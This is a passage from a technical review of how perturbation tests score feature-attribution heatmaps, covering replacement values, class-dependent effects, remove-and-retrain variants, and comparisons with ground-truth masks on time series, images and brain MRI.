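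Tomsett and colleagues trace this partly to how the replacement and the order interact. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition both give low scores to large areas of even colour. Replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that the network uses, so the output stays high and the least-relevant-first score is good. In most-relevant-first order, the same replacement gives these methods worse scores, because overwriting an edge with the average colour changes its contrast but leaves an edge in place. Random colours destroy the edge more thoroughly, and both methods got better most-relevant-first scores when these were used.

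Negative attributions also contributed. Gradient × input and SHAP can give negative scores, and a least-relevant-first test removes the most negative pixels first. This should raise the output, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the pictures, so the output could hardly rise on those pictures. On the 1,600 pictures where its confidence was 80% or lower, the methods with negative scores beat a random order. Researchers therefore have to decide whether "least relevant" means the most negative score or the score closest to zero, and this choice can change which method looks best.

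The two orders measure different things, so they don't have to agree for a test to be useful. But Tomsett and colleagues found that the correlation between the two scores across pictures ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. Reporting only one order may therefore leave out a lot of information for some methods but little for others.

### Replacement values for time series

Researchers agree even less about what counts as an empty value in time series. Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, compared seven attribution methods under 16 replacement strategies. Nine strategies alter single time points, and seven alter stretches covering a tenth of the series. The researchers replaced more and more of each series' highest-scored points, up to three quarters of them, and counted how many predictions changed at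 any stage.

One of their datasets, FordA, contains 3,601 training series of 500 time points each, recorded from engines with and without a particular fault. When they set single points to zero, Occlusion ranked first with 2,029 changed predictions, while the other six methods changed between 1,743 and 1,746. When they replaced whole stretches with values far below the normal range, Occlusion ranked last with 1,639, and the plain gradient ranked first with 2,088.

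Occlusion may have had an advantage with zeros, because the standard software for it also replaces values with zero. However, it came last with the same replacement on FordB, a similar dataset. Schlegel and Keim regard the extreme values as a kind of adversarial attack that shows little about how the network handles real data. This is a good reason to discount the gradient's first place on FordA, but the researcher has to know it before choosing the replacement. Counting changes at any stage is also lenient, since a heatmap gets the same credit whether the prediction changes after 1% of the points are replaced or after 75%.

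Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) make a much larger comparison in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*. It covers 23 replacements, 12 attribution methods including a random one, five datasets and five kinds of network, with five trained copies of each. They use a degradation score that gives more weight to the early steps, and combine it with how consistently the score has the same sign across series to get an index from 0 to 1.

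For one ResNet trained on FordA, the highest index any attribution method reached was 0.45 with padding, which fills a removed stretch with the last value before it, 0.40 with zeros, 0.23 with uniform noise, and 0.20 with each value subtracted from the maximum of the series. With values a hundred times larger than any in the series, it was 0.00, because the output collapses at once in either order of removal. An untrained network never scored above 0.006 with any replacement. A score near zero can therefore mean that the heatmaps are poor, the replacement is unsuitable, or the network has learned nothing.

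The choice of replacement values can change how attribution methods rank as well as how high they score. In a worked example from Šimić and colleagues, feature ablation, which works like Occlusion, ranks first of four methods when the replacement is uniform noise and third when it is the average of the series. Across all datasets and networks, mean scores were highest when the replacement was zero, the series average, or the output of a filter that keeps only sharp local changes. Blurring scored as low as the absurdly large values because it removes the noise and keeps the trend, which the network probably uses. The size of the altered regions mattered less, although altering 10% of the series at a time generally gave lower scores than altering 2.5%.

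The choice of replacement values can even turn a good score into a bad one. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) scored Occlusion heatmaps for a ResNet on Wafer, a dataset of sensor recordings from semiconductor production. Replacing each point with the average of the stretch leading up to it gave a degradation score of 0.329. Replacing points with random noise that had the same mean and standard deviation as the series gave −0.164, which would normally suggest that the heatmaps ranked the points in reverse order of importance.

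### Scores that come from one class

Baer and colleagues mainly found that a respectable average degradation score can come almost entirely from one class. They tested two convolutional networks, a ResNet and InceptionTime, on four datasets, three of which have two classes. They explained 300 test series per class with five attribution methods, altered 2% of the time points at each step until they reached 50%, and calculated the score separately for each class.

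To take the difference into account, they subtract a penalty from the mean score. For two classes with mean scores DS₀ and DS₁, the adjusted score is

adjusted DS = mean DS − ½ · |DS₁ − DS₀|.

With equal numbers of samples from both classes, the adjusted score equals the score of the worse class. If the classes score 1 and 0, for example, the mean is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5, and the adjusted score is 0. We can therefore recover both class scores from the study's mean and adjusted scores. The table shows the recovered scores for Occlusion with zero as the replacement value.

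| Dataset and network | Mean | Better class | Worse class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, ResNet | 0.130 | 0.255 | 0.005 |
| FordA, InceptionTime | 0.205 | 0.411 | −0.001 |
| FordB, ResNet | 0.058 | 0.106 | 0.010 |
| FordB, InceptionTime | 0.103 | 0.191 | 0.015 |
| Wafer, ResNet | 0.138 | 0.263 | 0.013 |
| Wafer, InceptionTime | 0.278 | 0.540 | 0.016 |

In all six cases, the worse class scored almost zero, so for half of the series it hardly mattered whether the researcher altered the highest-scored or the lowest-scored points. The effect was weaker on the fourth dataset, ElectricDevices, where the ResNet's mean of 0.271 fell only to 0.226. That dataset has seven classes, and averaging the differences over all pairs of classes can hide a large difference between two of them.

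Baer and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to associate the replacement value with one of the classes. In the curves with peaks and valleys, for example, setting a stretch to zero can create a valley. This lowers the output for a curve with a peak. If the curve already has a valley, the new one adds evidence for its class, so the output stays high no matter how well the heatmap marks the original valley.

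The scores for constant replacement values fit this explanation. On FordB with InceptionTime and Occlusion, the adjusted score was 0.039 when the replacement value was 0.5, 0.015 when it was 0, and −0.076 when it was −1. The archive standardises its series to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so all three values lie well within the normal range.

The same explanation would account for a repeated count in Schlegel and Keim's results. On FordB, replacing the marked points with zeros changed exactly 1,777 of 3,636 predictions for six of their seven attribution methods, and the same number recurs for most of the other single-point replacements. The smaller class makes up 48.8% of the training series, or about 1,774. It looks as if the network assigned nearly every heavily altered series to the larger class, whichever points the heatmap had marked. Schlegel and Keim suspect that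 this network learned to recognise one class and put everything else in the other.

If classes respond so differently, the score also depends on how many series of each class are in the test set. In the Wafer example with the average of the preceding stretch, the two classes score 0.620 and 0.038, which gives the mean of 0.329. The full Wafer test set is 89% one class. With the same network, heatmaps and settings, averaging over all its series would give about 0.56 if the common class has the higher score and about 0.10 if the rare class does.

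A gap between classes can also have causes other than a flawed test. The attribution method may explain one class better than the other. The network may also detect a fault from a specific pattern and output "no fault" whenever that pattern is absent. Removing any one stretch of a fault-free series would then leave the output unchanged, so even a correct heatmap would score close to zero. Baer and colleagues cannot distinguish these explanations from the effect of a biased replacement value because their datasets have no ground-truth masks.

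Scores also vary between individual inputs. Tomsett and colleagues ranked the attribution methods separately on each test picture and measured the agreement between these rankings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every picture gives the same ranking and about 0 if the agreement is no better than chance. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Averaging over 10,000 pictures made the average scores very precise, but they were a poor guide to which method would score best on the next picture. Some of this variation may be real, since different methods can be better on different pictures. Either way, a high average is weak evidence that a particular heatmap is correct.

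### Settings that suit one network and not another

A correctness score should depend on the model, because the heatmap is supposed to explain that model. Unfortunately, the suitable settings depend on the model too. Šimić and colleagues looked for the replacement for the removed stretch that gave the highest index on each dataset and network. With a ResNet, the best choice was linear interpolation on FordA, the average of the removed stretch on FordB, and a copy of the neighbouring stretch on two sets of fetal heart recordings. FordA and FordB concern the same kind of engine fault, but the FordB recordings are noisier.

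The best replacement also changed when they kept the data and swapped the network. These are the results for one of the heart datasets.

| Network | Best replacement | Highest index |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Zero or the average | 0.716 |
| ResNet | Copy of the stretch to the left | 0.813 |
| LSTM, which reads the series step by step | Copy of the values on both sides | 0.772 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Original values mixed with noise | 0.834 |
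| Vision transformer | Zero or the average | 0.773 |

Inception and ResNet are both convolutional networks, and both reached about 95% accuracy here. Šimić and colleagues suspect that they nevertheless learned to recognise the classes in different ways, perhaps because their filters differ in size. The exact winners are less certain than they appear in the table, because the leading replacements for a network often differ by no more than the variation among its five trained copies, and because zero and the average are the same for standardised series. The change from constant values to copied stretches is more meaningful than which replacement ranks first.

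"Best" here means the replacement under which some attribution method separates the two orders most clearly and consistently. This separation is a reasonable sign that the test is sensitive, but it doesn't prove that the test is accurate, because a replacement can also widen the gap by adding evidence for another class in the regions the heatmap highlights.

Baer and colleagues found a similar dependence on the network. On FordB and Wafer, random noise gave relatively high scores for several attribution methods with InceptionTime, but zero or a local average worked better with the ResNet. For photographs, Picard and colleagues took nine networks and generated an image for each that left the network's last internal layer close to zero. These "empty" images differed greatly between networks.

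A researcher therefore cannot choose suitable replacement values by studying the data alone. Even a generator that fills gaps with perfectly realistic values learns only what the data look like, and Šimić and colleagues point out that this may differ from what a particular network relies on.

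## Making perturbation scores less dependent on parameter choices

Researchers have tried to fix perturbation tests by making the altered inputs less unusual for the model, by combining results from several settings, or both. Several of these fixes have made rankings of attribution methods more stable when the settings change, which helps researchers compare methods on one model. To measure how correct a heatmap is, a score of 0.6 must also mean the same thing for another model or protocol, and none of these fixes ensures that by itself.

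### Retraining the model after removing features

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") so that altered pictures are no longer out-of-distribution for the network being tested. The researcher computes heatmaps for all training and test pictures, replaces the highest-scored pixels with an uninformative value, and trains a new network on the altered training pictures. If accuracy on the altered test pictures is low even after retraining, the removed pixels probably contained information about the class.

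In a check of ROAR on artificial data, accuracy did not fall until removal reached the informative features, at 75%. The test takes a lot of computation because the researcher trains five networks for each attribution method at each level of removal. Ten methods at five levels would require 250 networks. Redundant features remain a problem, since accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

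More fundamentally, ROAR never tests the network that the heatmaps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR therefore indicates how well an attribution method finds the key features of the dataset, rather than those of a particular model. In the earlier example, 30 points in a series shift up or down and a model uses only the edges of the shift, so a correct heatmap marks four points. When those points are removed, a new network can average the remaining 28 shifted points, so accuracy hardly falls and the correct heatmap gets a poor score.

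The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If heatmaps for birds outline the bird, a retrained network can recognise the bird-shaped hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reduces this leak with noisy linear imputation, which fills removed pixels with a weighted average of their neighbours plus noise. The filled area blends into its surroundings, so its outline is harder to detect.

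With this replacement, retraining made little difference to the ranking of eight attribution methods. The rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84 when the most relevant features were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. The paper therefore proposes ROAD, "remove and debias", which uses the same replacement without retraining. ROAD takes much less computation and tests the original network. The two procedures agree closely, but they could share a bias.

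ROAR and ROAD do seem to share a bias towards blurry heatmaps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that processing a heatmap without using the model or the data can often improve its ROAR score, even though such processing cannot add information about the model, by a theorem called the data processing inequality. The paper traces the improvement to the bias towards blurry heatmaps, which appeared on three image datasets and also in ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a case of this. Its method did slightly worse on ROAR than two methods with smoother heatmaps, and smoothing its heatmaps closed the gap.

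Much of the bias probably arises because a network can often infer scattered missing pixels from the pixels around them, whereas using a blurred heatmap removes the whole area. Blurring can also make a noisy heatmap more accurate at each pixel, as averaging does for noisy measurements, so a better score after blurring isn't always an error. A researcher can't tell from the ROAR score alone which of these happened.

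### Training the model on deletions before the test

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) divide each picture into patches and train the network on pictures with one patch deleted. Because they do this before computing any heatmaps, they avoid both the unfamiliar inputs and the leak. They then delete each patch in turn from a test picture and record how far the output falls. The in-domain single deletion score is the rank correlation between these falls and the amount of attribution in each patch.

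Suppose deleting four patches lowers the output by 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, and a heatmap gives them attributions of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The heatmap swaps the second and third patches but otherwise orders them correctly, so the rank correlation is 0.8.

The network is trained on pictures with deleted patches, so the altered pictures resemble its training data. The choice of patch does not depend on the picture's content, so the position of the gap gives no information about the class. Unlike ROAR, the test also measures the network that the heatmaps explain. Hesse and colleagues report consistent results across different training seeds and replacement images.

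They ranked 23 attribution methods this way. Integrated Gradients could beat both perturbation-based methods and methods related to Grad-CAM, and networks with built-in explanations scored far higher than standard ones. Taking absolute values of the attributions lowered the scores, which makes sense because deleting evidence against a class raises the output, and a heatmap without signs can't show that.

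The result applies to a network trained on deletions, which may use different features from the deployed network. Deleting one patch at a time also misses redundant evidence, as does deleting one bird part at a time in FunnyBirds.

### Building the replacement from the model

Picard and colleagues leave the network unchanged and replace pixels with those of its "empty" image, which brings the last internal layer close to zero. For this image, the output depends on little besides the constant terms of the final layer. To make the image more natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its dataset average and search only over the phases, which determine where the patterns lie.

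This picture removed information more effectively than the fixed replacements while staying closer to the training data. That improves on the trade-off they had found among the usual choices, but it doesn't show that the resulting rankings are correct. They acknowledge that the search may not find the best solution.

Even a perfect solution need not be unique. In the linear model f = 3a + b, the replacements a = 0, b = 0 and a = −1, b = 3 both give an output of zero. For the input a = 1, b = 5, replacing features with zeros gives contributions of 3 for a and 5 for b. Replacing them with a = −1, b = 3 gives 6 and 2, so the best deletion order reverses. Picard and colleagues impose more conditions than this, but an image has far more pixels than the last internal layer has values, so many different solutions probably remain.

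Each network also gets its own replacement image. This may make the test fairer to each network, but scores from two networks are then based on different comparisons.

### Combining the two removal orders

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, trace much of the disagreement between removal orders to how quickly the output falls when a researcher removes features at random. Let R be the area under that random curve, with the output between 0 and 1. A heatmap's improvement over random removal is

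most-relevant-first gain = R − A_most, at most R

least-relevant-first gain = A_least − R, at most 1 − R

where A_most and A_least are the areas under the heatmap's two curves. If a harsh replacement makes R equal to 0.1, even an excellent heatmap can gain only 0.1 in most-relevant-first order, so the differences between methods are small and easily change. With a gentle replacement, R is high and the least-relevant-first order has this problem instead.

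Adding the gains cancels R:

symmetric relevance gain = A_least − A_most.

This is the gap between the two curves that Samek and colleagues defined in 2015. A random heatmap scores zero on average, and the theoretical maximum is 1 whichever replacement is used.

Blücher and colleagues tested the combined measure on 100 photographs with 40 set-ups, which combined five replacements, four sizes of region and two versions of ResNet50. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings of the methods in most-relevant-first order and 23 in least-relevant-first order, but only 7 with the combined measure. The remaining disagreements involved neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The combined scores also varied less across set-ups. For LRP, the variance was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate gains.

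Picard and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 attribution methods, 10 replacements and 14,000 explanations, and found that the ranking still depended on the replacement. In their view, the results differ because the earlier study lacked replacements that remove a lot of information. Some of the extra changes in ranking may also be swaps between methods with similar scores, because 12 methods can be ordered in about 479 million ways, compared with 720 for six. Still, the stability that Blücher and colleagues found does not hold for every reasonable choice of methods and replacements.

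The score is also harder to interpret than its fixed maximum suggests, because the best achievable score can differ between two inputs to the same model. The earlier curve had two identical peaks and three stretches of background, and the output was 0.9 if at least one peak was present and 0.1 otherwise. For a perfect ranking, the gaps after each removal are 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, an average of 0.48. With one peak and four stretches of background, a perfect ranking scores 0.64. Blücher and colleagues' best result in their final benchmark, 0.47 for Shapley values, therefore doesn't mean that the heatmaps were about half correct.

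### Averaging over settings and comparing with a reference

If nobody knows the right settings, a researcher can use many and average the results. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the mean resilience rank, which ranks M attribution methods from 0 to M − 1 under each of S settings:

mean resilience rank = (1/S) · Σₛ (rankₛ / M).

When a low perturbation score is good, a low rank is good too. Averaged over the four image datasets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the plain gradient 0.41. The plain gradient had come first on three of the four datasets under the usual settings, so averaging changed the conclusion considerably. But the scores varied widely across settings, so LRP's small lead over KernelSHAP means little.

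Averaging makes it harder to pick a setting that favours one method, but someone still has to choose which settings to include. In this case, 12 of the 18 settings used one of two kinds of noise and 6 used blur, so a bias common to both kinds of noise counted twice as much as one specific to blur. The amount of computation also grows with each added setting or method.

The result also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. A method that always ranks second out of three gets a score of 0.33. Adding a fourth method that always ranks last lowers this score to 0.25, although the heatmaps have not changed. Wickstrøm and colleagues themselves say that the ranks do not allow meaningful comparisons across tasks.

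Comparing against a reference ranking puts a score in context with less computation. In *Evaluate with the Inverse*, Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025) reverse a heatmap's ranking, subtract the reversed ranking's score from the original score, and call the difference the quality gap estimate. For a perturbation curve, this estimate is the same calculation as the symmetric relevance gain, but it also works with localisation and other metrics.

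Researchers more often use a random heatmap as the reference, but a single random heatmap may score unusually well or badly. To see how much this matters, Eiras-Franco and colleagues computed the perturbation score of every possible ranking for inputs from two small tables, one with 9 features (362,880 rankings) and one with 10 (3,628,800 rankings). In the larger table, the gap estimate kept 85% of pairs of rankings in the same order as the original score. The usual approach had to average the scores of more than six random rankings to match this, whereas the gap estimate needs only one extra score.

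A positive gap shows that a heatmap did better than its reverse, and a gap near zero suggests that its ranking is no better than average. But Eiras-Franco and colleagues judge the reference by how well it preserves the order of the original scores, so if that order is biased, the bias largely remains.

Researchers can also test the metric itself. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* introduces MetaQuantus, which checks whether a metric's results stay similar after small changes that should not matter and shift after disruptive changes that should. This test needs no ground-truth explanations and can expose a metric that is too noisy or barely depends on the model. However, a metric with a constant bias could pass. For example, a metric that is biased toward blurry heatmaps could give similar scores when the input is slightly noisy and different scores when researchers scramble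 the network's weights.

### Controlling how much text a language model keeps

Some perturbation tests for language models give an unfair advantage to methods with high average scores. In the soft tests that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, a token's attribution score is the probability of keeping or removing it, depending on the test. If a method gives most tokens high scores, the sufficiency test keeps more of the text, and the output stays closer to the original for that reason alone.

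*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* shows the problem on film reviews with a Llama model. Random scores kept 80 tokens on average, while six established methods kept between 8 and 21. The random scores also had a better sufficiency result than all six.

The paper's fix is to raise each score to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of tokens. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 average 0.29. Taking their square roots gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which raises the average to 0.45 without changing the order of the tokens. The test repeats this for shares from 5% to 95% and takes the area under the resulting curve.

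With this control, random scores came last in average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, as they should in a sound test. The comprehensiveness test, which removes tokens instead, improved less. On Llama, random scores still beat three of the eight attribution methods on average, and on Mistral they had the best result on one dataset of short film reviews.

Retaining the same amount of text also does not make scores comparable between datasets. On Llama, comprehensiveness ranged from 0.29 to 0.32 on those short reviews but from 1.56 to 2.40 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. BoolQ therefore dominates the average over the five datasets. The table shows how some of the averages change without BoolQ.

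| Attribution method | Average comprehensiveness, five datasets | Average without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method | 0.919 | 0.550 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.552 |
| Random | 0.779 | 0.502 |
| Attention | 0.768 | 0.567 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.766 | 0.568 |

Grad-ELLM falls from first place to fourth, and Value Zeroing rises from eighth of nine to first. A researcher could avoid this by averaging ranks instead, but would then have to give up interpreting the size of the scores.

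### Optimising heatmaps for the score

Møller and colleagues turned insertion and deletion into a training objective. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank an image's pixels for an existing classifier. Each training step keeps a random number of the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise. The second network learns to rank pixels so that the classifier still assigns a high probability to the class it originally predicted. After training, the second network produces a heatmap in a few milliseconds.

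Møller and colleagues tested Ra-NEM on 1,000 photographs and four classifiers, and scored each method by its insertion area minus its deletion area. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. It came first on three classifiers but only fifth on VGG16, an older convolutional network, where it scored 0.395 to RISE's 0.532. Training for the score does not guarantee the best score, probably because Ra-NEM predicts each heatmap from what it learned on other pictures, without testing the new picture.

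In a small comparison on one classifier, Ra-NEM also scored better than RISE and Integrated Gradients with every replacement the researchers used for scoring, but its own score varied from 0.261 with blur to 0.466 with zeros.

A high score shows that Ra-NEM finds pixels that strongly affect the classifier under these replacements, but not that those pixels explain the classifier's decision on the original picture. Training on deletion rewards a method for finding adversarial pixels like those in the photograph of the mountain dog.

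Two tests by Møller and colleagues give some evidence that Ra-NEM's result is not purely artificial. Its heatmaps changed when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, and changed little when they added slight noise to the picture. But these tests check whether a heatmap depends on the model and is stable, and a heatmap can pass both without being correct. The insertion and deletion scores are also not independent evidence of correctness, because Ra-NEM optimises its heatmaps for them.

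### Comparing scores between models

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, show why perturbation scores are hard to compare between models. They trained four networks to recognise defects on maps of semiconductor wafers. When pixels were replaced with zeros, a vision transformer explained by its attention weights had a deletion score of 0.211, while the other three networks, explained by Grad-CAM, scored between 0.432 and 0.525. Lower is better, so the transformer's heatmaps seemed more correct, but blurring the pixels instead reversed the order. Jia and colleagues conclude that the score is a property of the combination of model, attribution method and perturbation.

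The in-domain single deletion score is the strongest attempt to overcome this problem. It ensures that images with deletions are in-domain for every network, and it uses only the ranks of the output changes, not their sizes. A perfect ordering of the patches scores 1, and a random ordering scores 0 on average. Hesse and colleagues argue that the score, a rank correlation, rises only if a heatmap ranks the patches better, and they use it to compare networks.

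However, the score also depends on how many patches matter. Suppose a picture has 16 patches and a network relies on only one. Deleting any other patch barely changes the output, and the order of these small changes is essentially noise. A heatmap that ranks the important patch first and the rest at random gets an expected rank correlation of 0.18. If another network relies on eight patches to clearly different degrees, a heatmap that ranks those eight correctly and the rest at random gets 0.88. Both heatmaps correctly rank every patch that matters, so a score of 0.5 would mean something different for each network.

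This could affect comparisons between real networks. For example, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* reports lower scores for deeper and wider networks. Their heatmaps may be less correct, but the networks may also spread their evidence over the patches differently. A researcher could try dividing each score by the highest attainable score, but that requires deciding which small changes in output are real and which are noise.

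The number of patches matters for the same reason. If the researcher divides the picture into 64 patches instead of 16 and the first network still relies on only one, the expected correlation for its correct heatmap falls from 0.18 to about 0.05, even though the network and what it uses have not changed.

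## Applying both measures to the same explanations

If overlap with a mask and perturbation both measure correctness, heatmaps that score well on one should usually score well on the other. Researchers can check this with synthetic data, where they have both a mask and a trained network to run on altered inputs. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, compared the two measures this way and found that they often disagreed about which class had the better heatmaps.

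### Eight datasets with a known feature

Their earlier study used real data without masks, so it could not show whether the class with the lower perturbation scores really had worse heatmaps. Each series in the new study has 150 time points of independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus a feature at a random position. The feature is a level shift, a smooth pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend, and is of the same kind in both classes. In four datasets, the feature lasts 60 points in both classes but is twice as strong in class 1. In the other four, it is equally strong but lasts 30 points in class 0 and 60 in class 1.

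They standardised the series and trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on 1,000 series from each dataset. Accuracy was at least 90% in every case except InceptionTime on pulses of different strength, where it was 72%. They then explained 300 test series per dataset with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion. They measured overlap with the AUC-PR corrected for mask size. For the perturbation-based measure, they replaced values with zero or random noise and computed the degradation score, which is the average gap between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves.

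The table gives the overlap scores, averaged over the two networks and three attribution methods.

| Feature | Strength differs, class 0 | Strength differs, class 1 | Length differs, class 0 | Length differs, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Pulse | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Sine wave | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Trend | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

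Class 1 had the higher overlap in seven of the eight datasets, but class 0 had the higher degradation score in six of the eight. In at least five datasets, therefore, the class with the higher overlap had the lower degradation score. Within a class, the average rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. For sine waves of different strength, this correlation was negative for class 0 and positive for class 1.

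The weak correlations are less informative than the reversal. Series from the same class are similar, so their heatmaps may be about equally correct, and most of the remaining variation in their scores would then be noise. But noise is unlikely to make the class averages point in opposite directions in most of the datasets.

The direction of the reversal is also surprising. Altering part of a class 1 feature, which is strong or long, should make it look weaker or shorter and so more like class 0, while altering part of a class 0 feature should make it even less like class 1. If the networks classified only by the feature's strength or length, class 1 should have had the higher degradation scores.

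### How the design affects the comparison

Baer and colleagues altered as many points in each series as the feature contained. In the datasets where feature length differs between the classes, that was 30 points for class 0 and 60 for class 1. Suppose the gap between the two curves grows by 0.01 with each altered point in both classes. The average gap is then 0.155 over 30 points and 0.305 over 60, although each point matters equally. A longer test can also lower the score. If so much of the series becomes artificial that the output collapses in either order, the gap closes. The degradation scores of the two classes are therefore not on the same scale in these datasets. This cannot explain the whole reversal, because class 0 had the higher score in six datasets and feature length differs in only four.

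The overlap scores in the same four datasets have a similar problem. Suppose a heatmap highlights half of the feature and a tenth of the background equally brightly, and leaves everything else equally dim. The corrected AUC-PR is 0.22 if the feature has 30 points and 0.31 if it has 60. The correction gives random heatmaps the same score for both lengths, but a heatmap that is better than random can still score higher when the feature is longer. This may explain part of class 1's advantage.

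Standardising the series also gives the networks a cue outside the mask. A stronger feature raises a series' standard deviation, and dividing by a larger standard deviation shrinks the background more. When the classes differ in the strength of a sine wave, the standardised background has a standard deviation of about 0.91 in class 0 and 0.75 in class 1. Someone who knew where the feature was could tell the classes apart more than 90% of the time from the spread of the other 90 points alone. Nobody knows whether the networks used this cue, but if they did, a correct heatmap would mark some of the background, which would lower its overlap with the mask.

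The same cue, the spread of the background, can also distort the perturbation test. Baer and colleagues replaced points with noise with a standard deviation of 1, to match the background before standardising. After standardising, the background has a smaller spread than this noise in both classes, especially in class 1. Replacing background points with the noise therefore makes a class 1 series look more like class 0, which would lower the degradation score for class 1 if the network relied on this cue. Replacing them with zeros would have the opposite effect because it reduces the spread, so this can be at most part of the explanation.

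Finally, the mask may not cover the right points even without the standardising. Baer and colleagues suspect that heatmaps of level shifts highlight the points where the level changes, which would be correct for a network that uses only those edges. The average overlap for long level shifts was 0.01, but the plain gradient scored 0.48 on the ResNet and the other five combinations all scored below zero. When the classes differ in feature length, a network has to use the noise after a short feature's 30 points to recognise that the feature has ended, and the mask leaves that noise out.

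Baer and colleagues conclude that attribution methods really perform differently across classes, because both measures show differences. This is uncertain, since both measures treat the classes differently in some of the datasets, and the mask may fit one class better than the other. It is safer to accept their main conclusion that a good perturbation score is weak evidence that a heatmap marks the feature that separates the classes, since this holds whichever measure is at fault.

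### A training change tested on brain scans

The two measures can also give different answers about whether a change to training has improved a network's explanations. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They compared ordinary training with a version that also rewards consistent Grad-CAM heatmaps, meaning that flipping or cropping an image flips or crops its heatmap in the same way. Neither version used the tumour outlines drawn by radiologists.

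They split the patients into five groups, tested on each group in turn, and averaged the results. IROF, the third perturbation metric in the table, removes regions of neighbouring pixels in order of their average attribution.

| Metric | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, higher is better | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Mass accuracy, higher is better | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion, higher is better | 0.73 | 0.78 |
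| Deletion, lower is better | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF, higher is better | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both overlap scores rose for all three tumour types. Among the perturbation-based scores, insertion improved, deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that better overlap with the tumour should not count as evidence of a general gain in faithfulness.

The insertion and deletion results may not actually conflict. Both areas rose by 0.05, so the difference between them is 0.37 with either kind of training. This would happen if the second network gave slightly higher probabilities to altered pictures, with no change in how well its heatmaps ranked the pixels. On this reading, all three perturbation metrics indicate that little changed. The changes of 0.05 are also smaller than the standard deviation across the five patient groups, which was 0.06 or 0.07, and all the networks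 used the same random seed.

The tumour outline is a poor ground-truth mask for these networks because a network need not use the region inside it to identify the tumour type. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, reached high accuracy on this dataset without giving their model any information about the tumour. They suggest this was possible because of how radiologists chose the slices. For example, the pituitary gland lies at the base of the brain, so a slice chosen to show a pituitary tumour also shows the anatomy around the gland, which a network could learn to recognise.

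The results for pituitary tumours seem to fit this. With ordinary training, the network classified 95% of them correctly, but its heatmaps hit the tumour in only 7% of cases and placed only 3% of their attribution on it. The same heatmaps had the best deletion score of the three tumour types, at 0.07, and the best IROF, at 0.91. This could mean that the network used the surrounding anatomy and the heatmaps correctly marked it, but the scores alone don't establish that.

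But the pituitary heatmaps also had the worst insertion score, 0.43. For meningiomas, another of the three types, insertion was excellent at 0.96 and deletion was very poor at 0.69. The simplest explanation is that the network tends to label altered pictures as meningiomas, whichever pixels remain. That would keep the output for "pituitary" low and the output for "meningioma" high throughout both tests. As in the time series with class-dependent scores, we can learn little about the heatmaps from these scores.

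The low overlap is also ambiguous. Akter and colleagues do not report the scores of a random heatmap, so it is unclear how far 3% is from chance. Grad-CAM's heatmaps here have only 12 × 12 cells for a 384 × 384-pixel image, and this coarse resolution may also have lowered the overlap, as on CLEVR-XAI.

The training change altered the network as well as its heatmaps. Higher overlap could therefore mean that the heatmaps became more accurate, that the new network relies more on the tumour, or that the heatmaps only became more plausible. Replacing the tumour with healthy-looking tissue in the test pictures would help to distinguish these possibilities. If this lowered the new network's output much more than the old one's, the new network probably relies more on the tumour.

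### Explanations already known to be right or wrong

A more direct way to test a perturbation metric is to apply it to an explanation known to be correct. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) does this with decision trees, which reach an output by checking one pixel after another. Only the pixels a tree checks for a given picture determine its output, so the study uses those pixels as the explanation. It weights them by impurity, a measure of how mixed the training examples are at each step of the tree.

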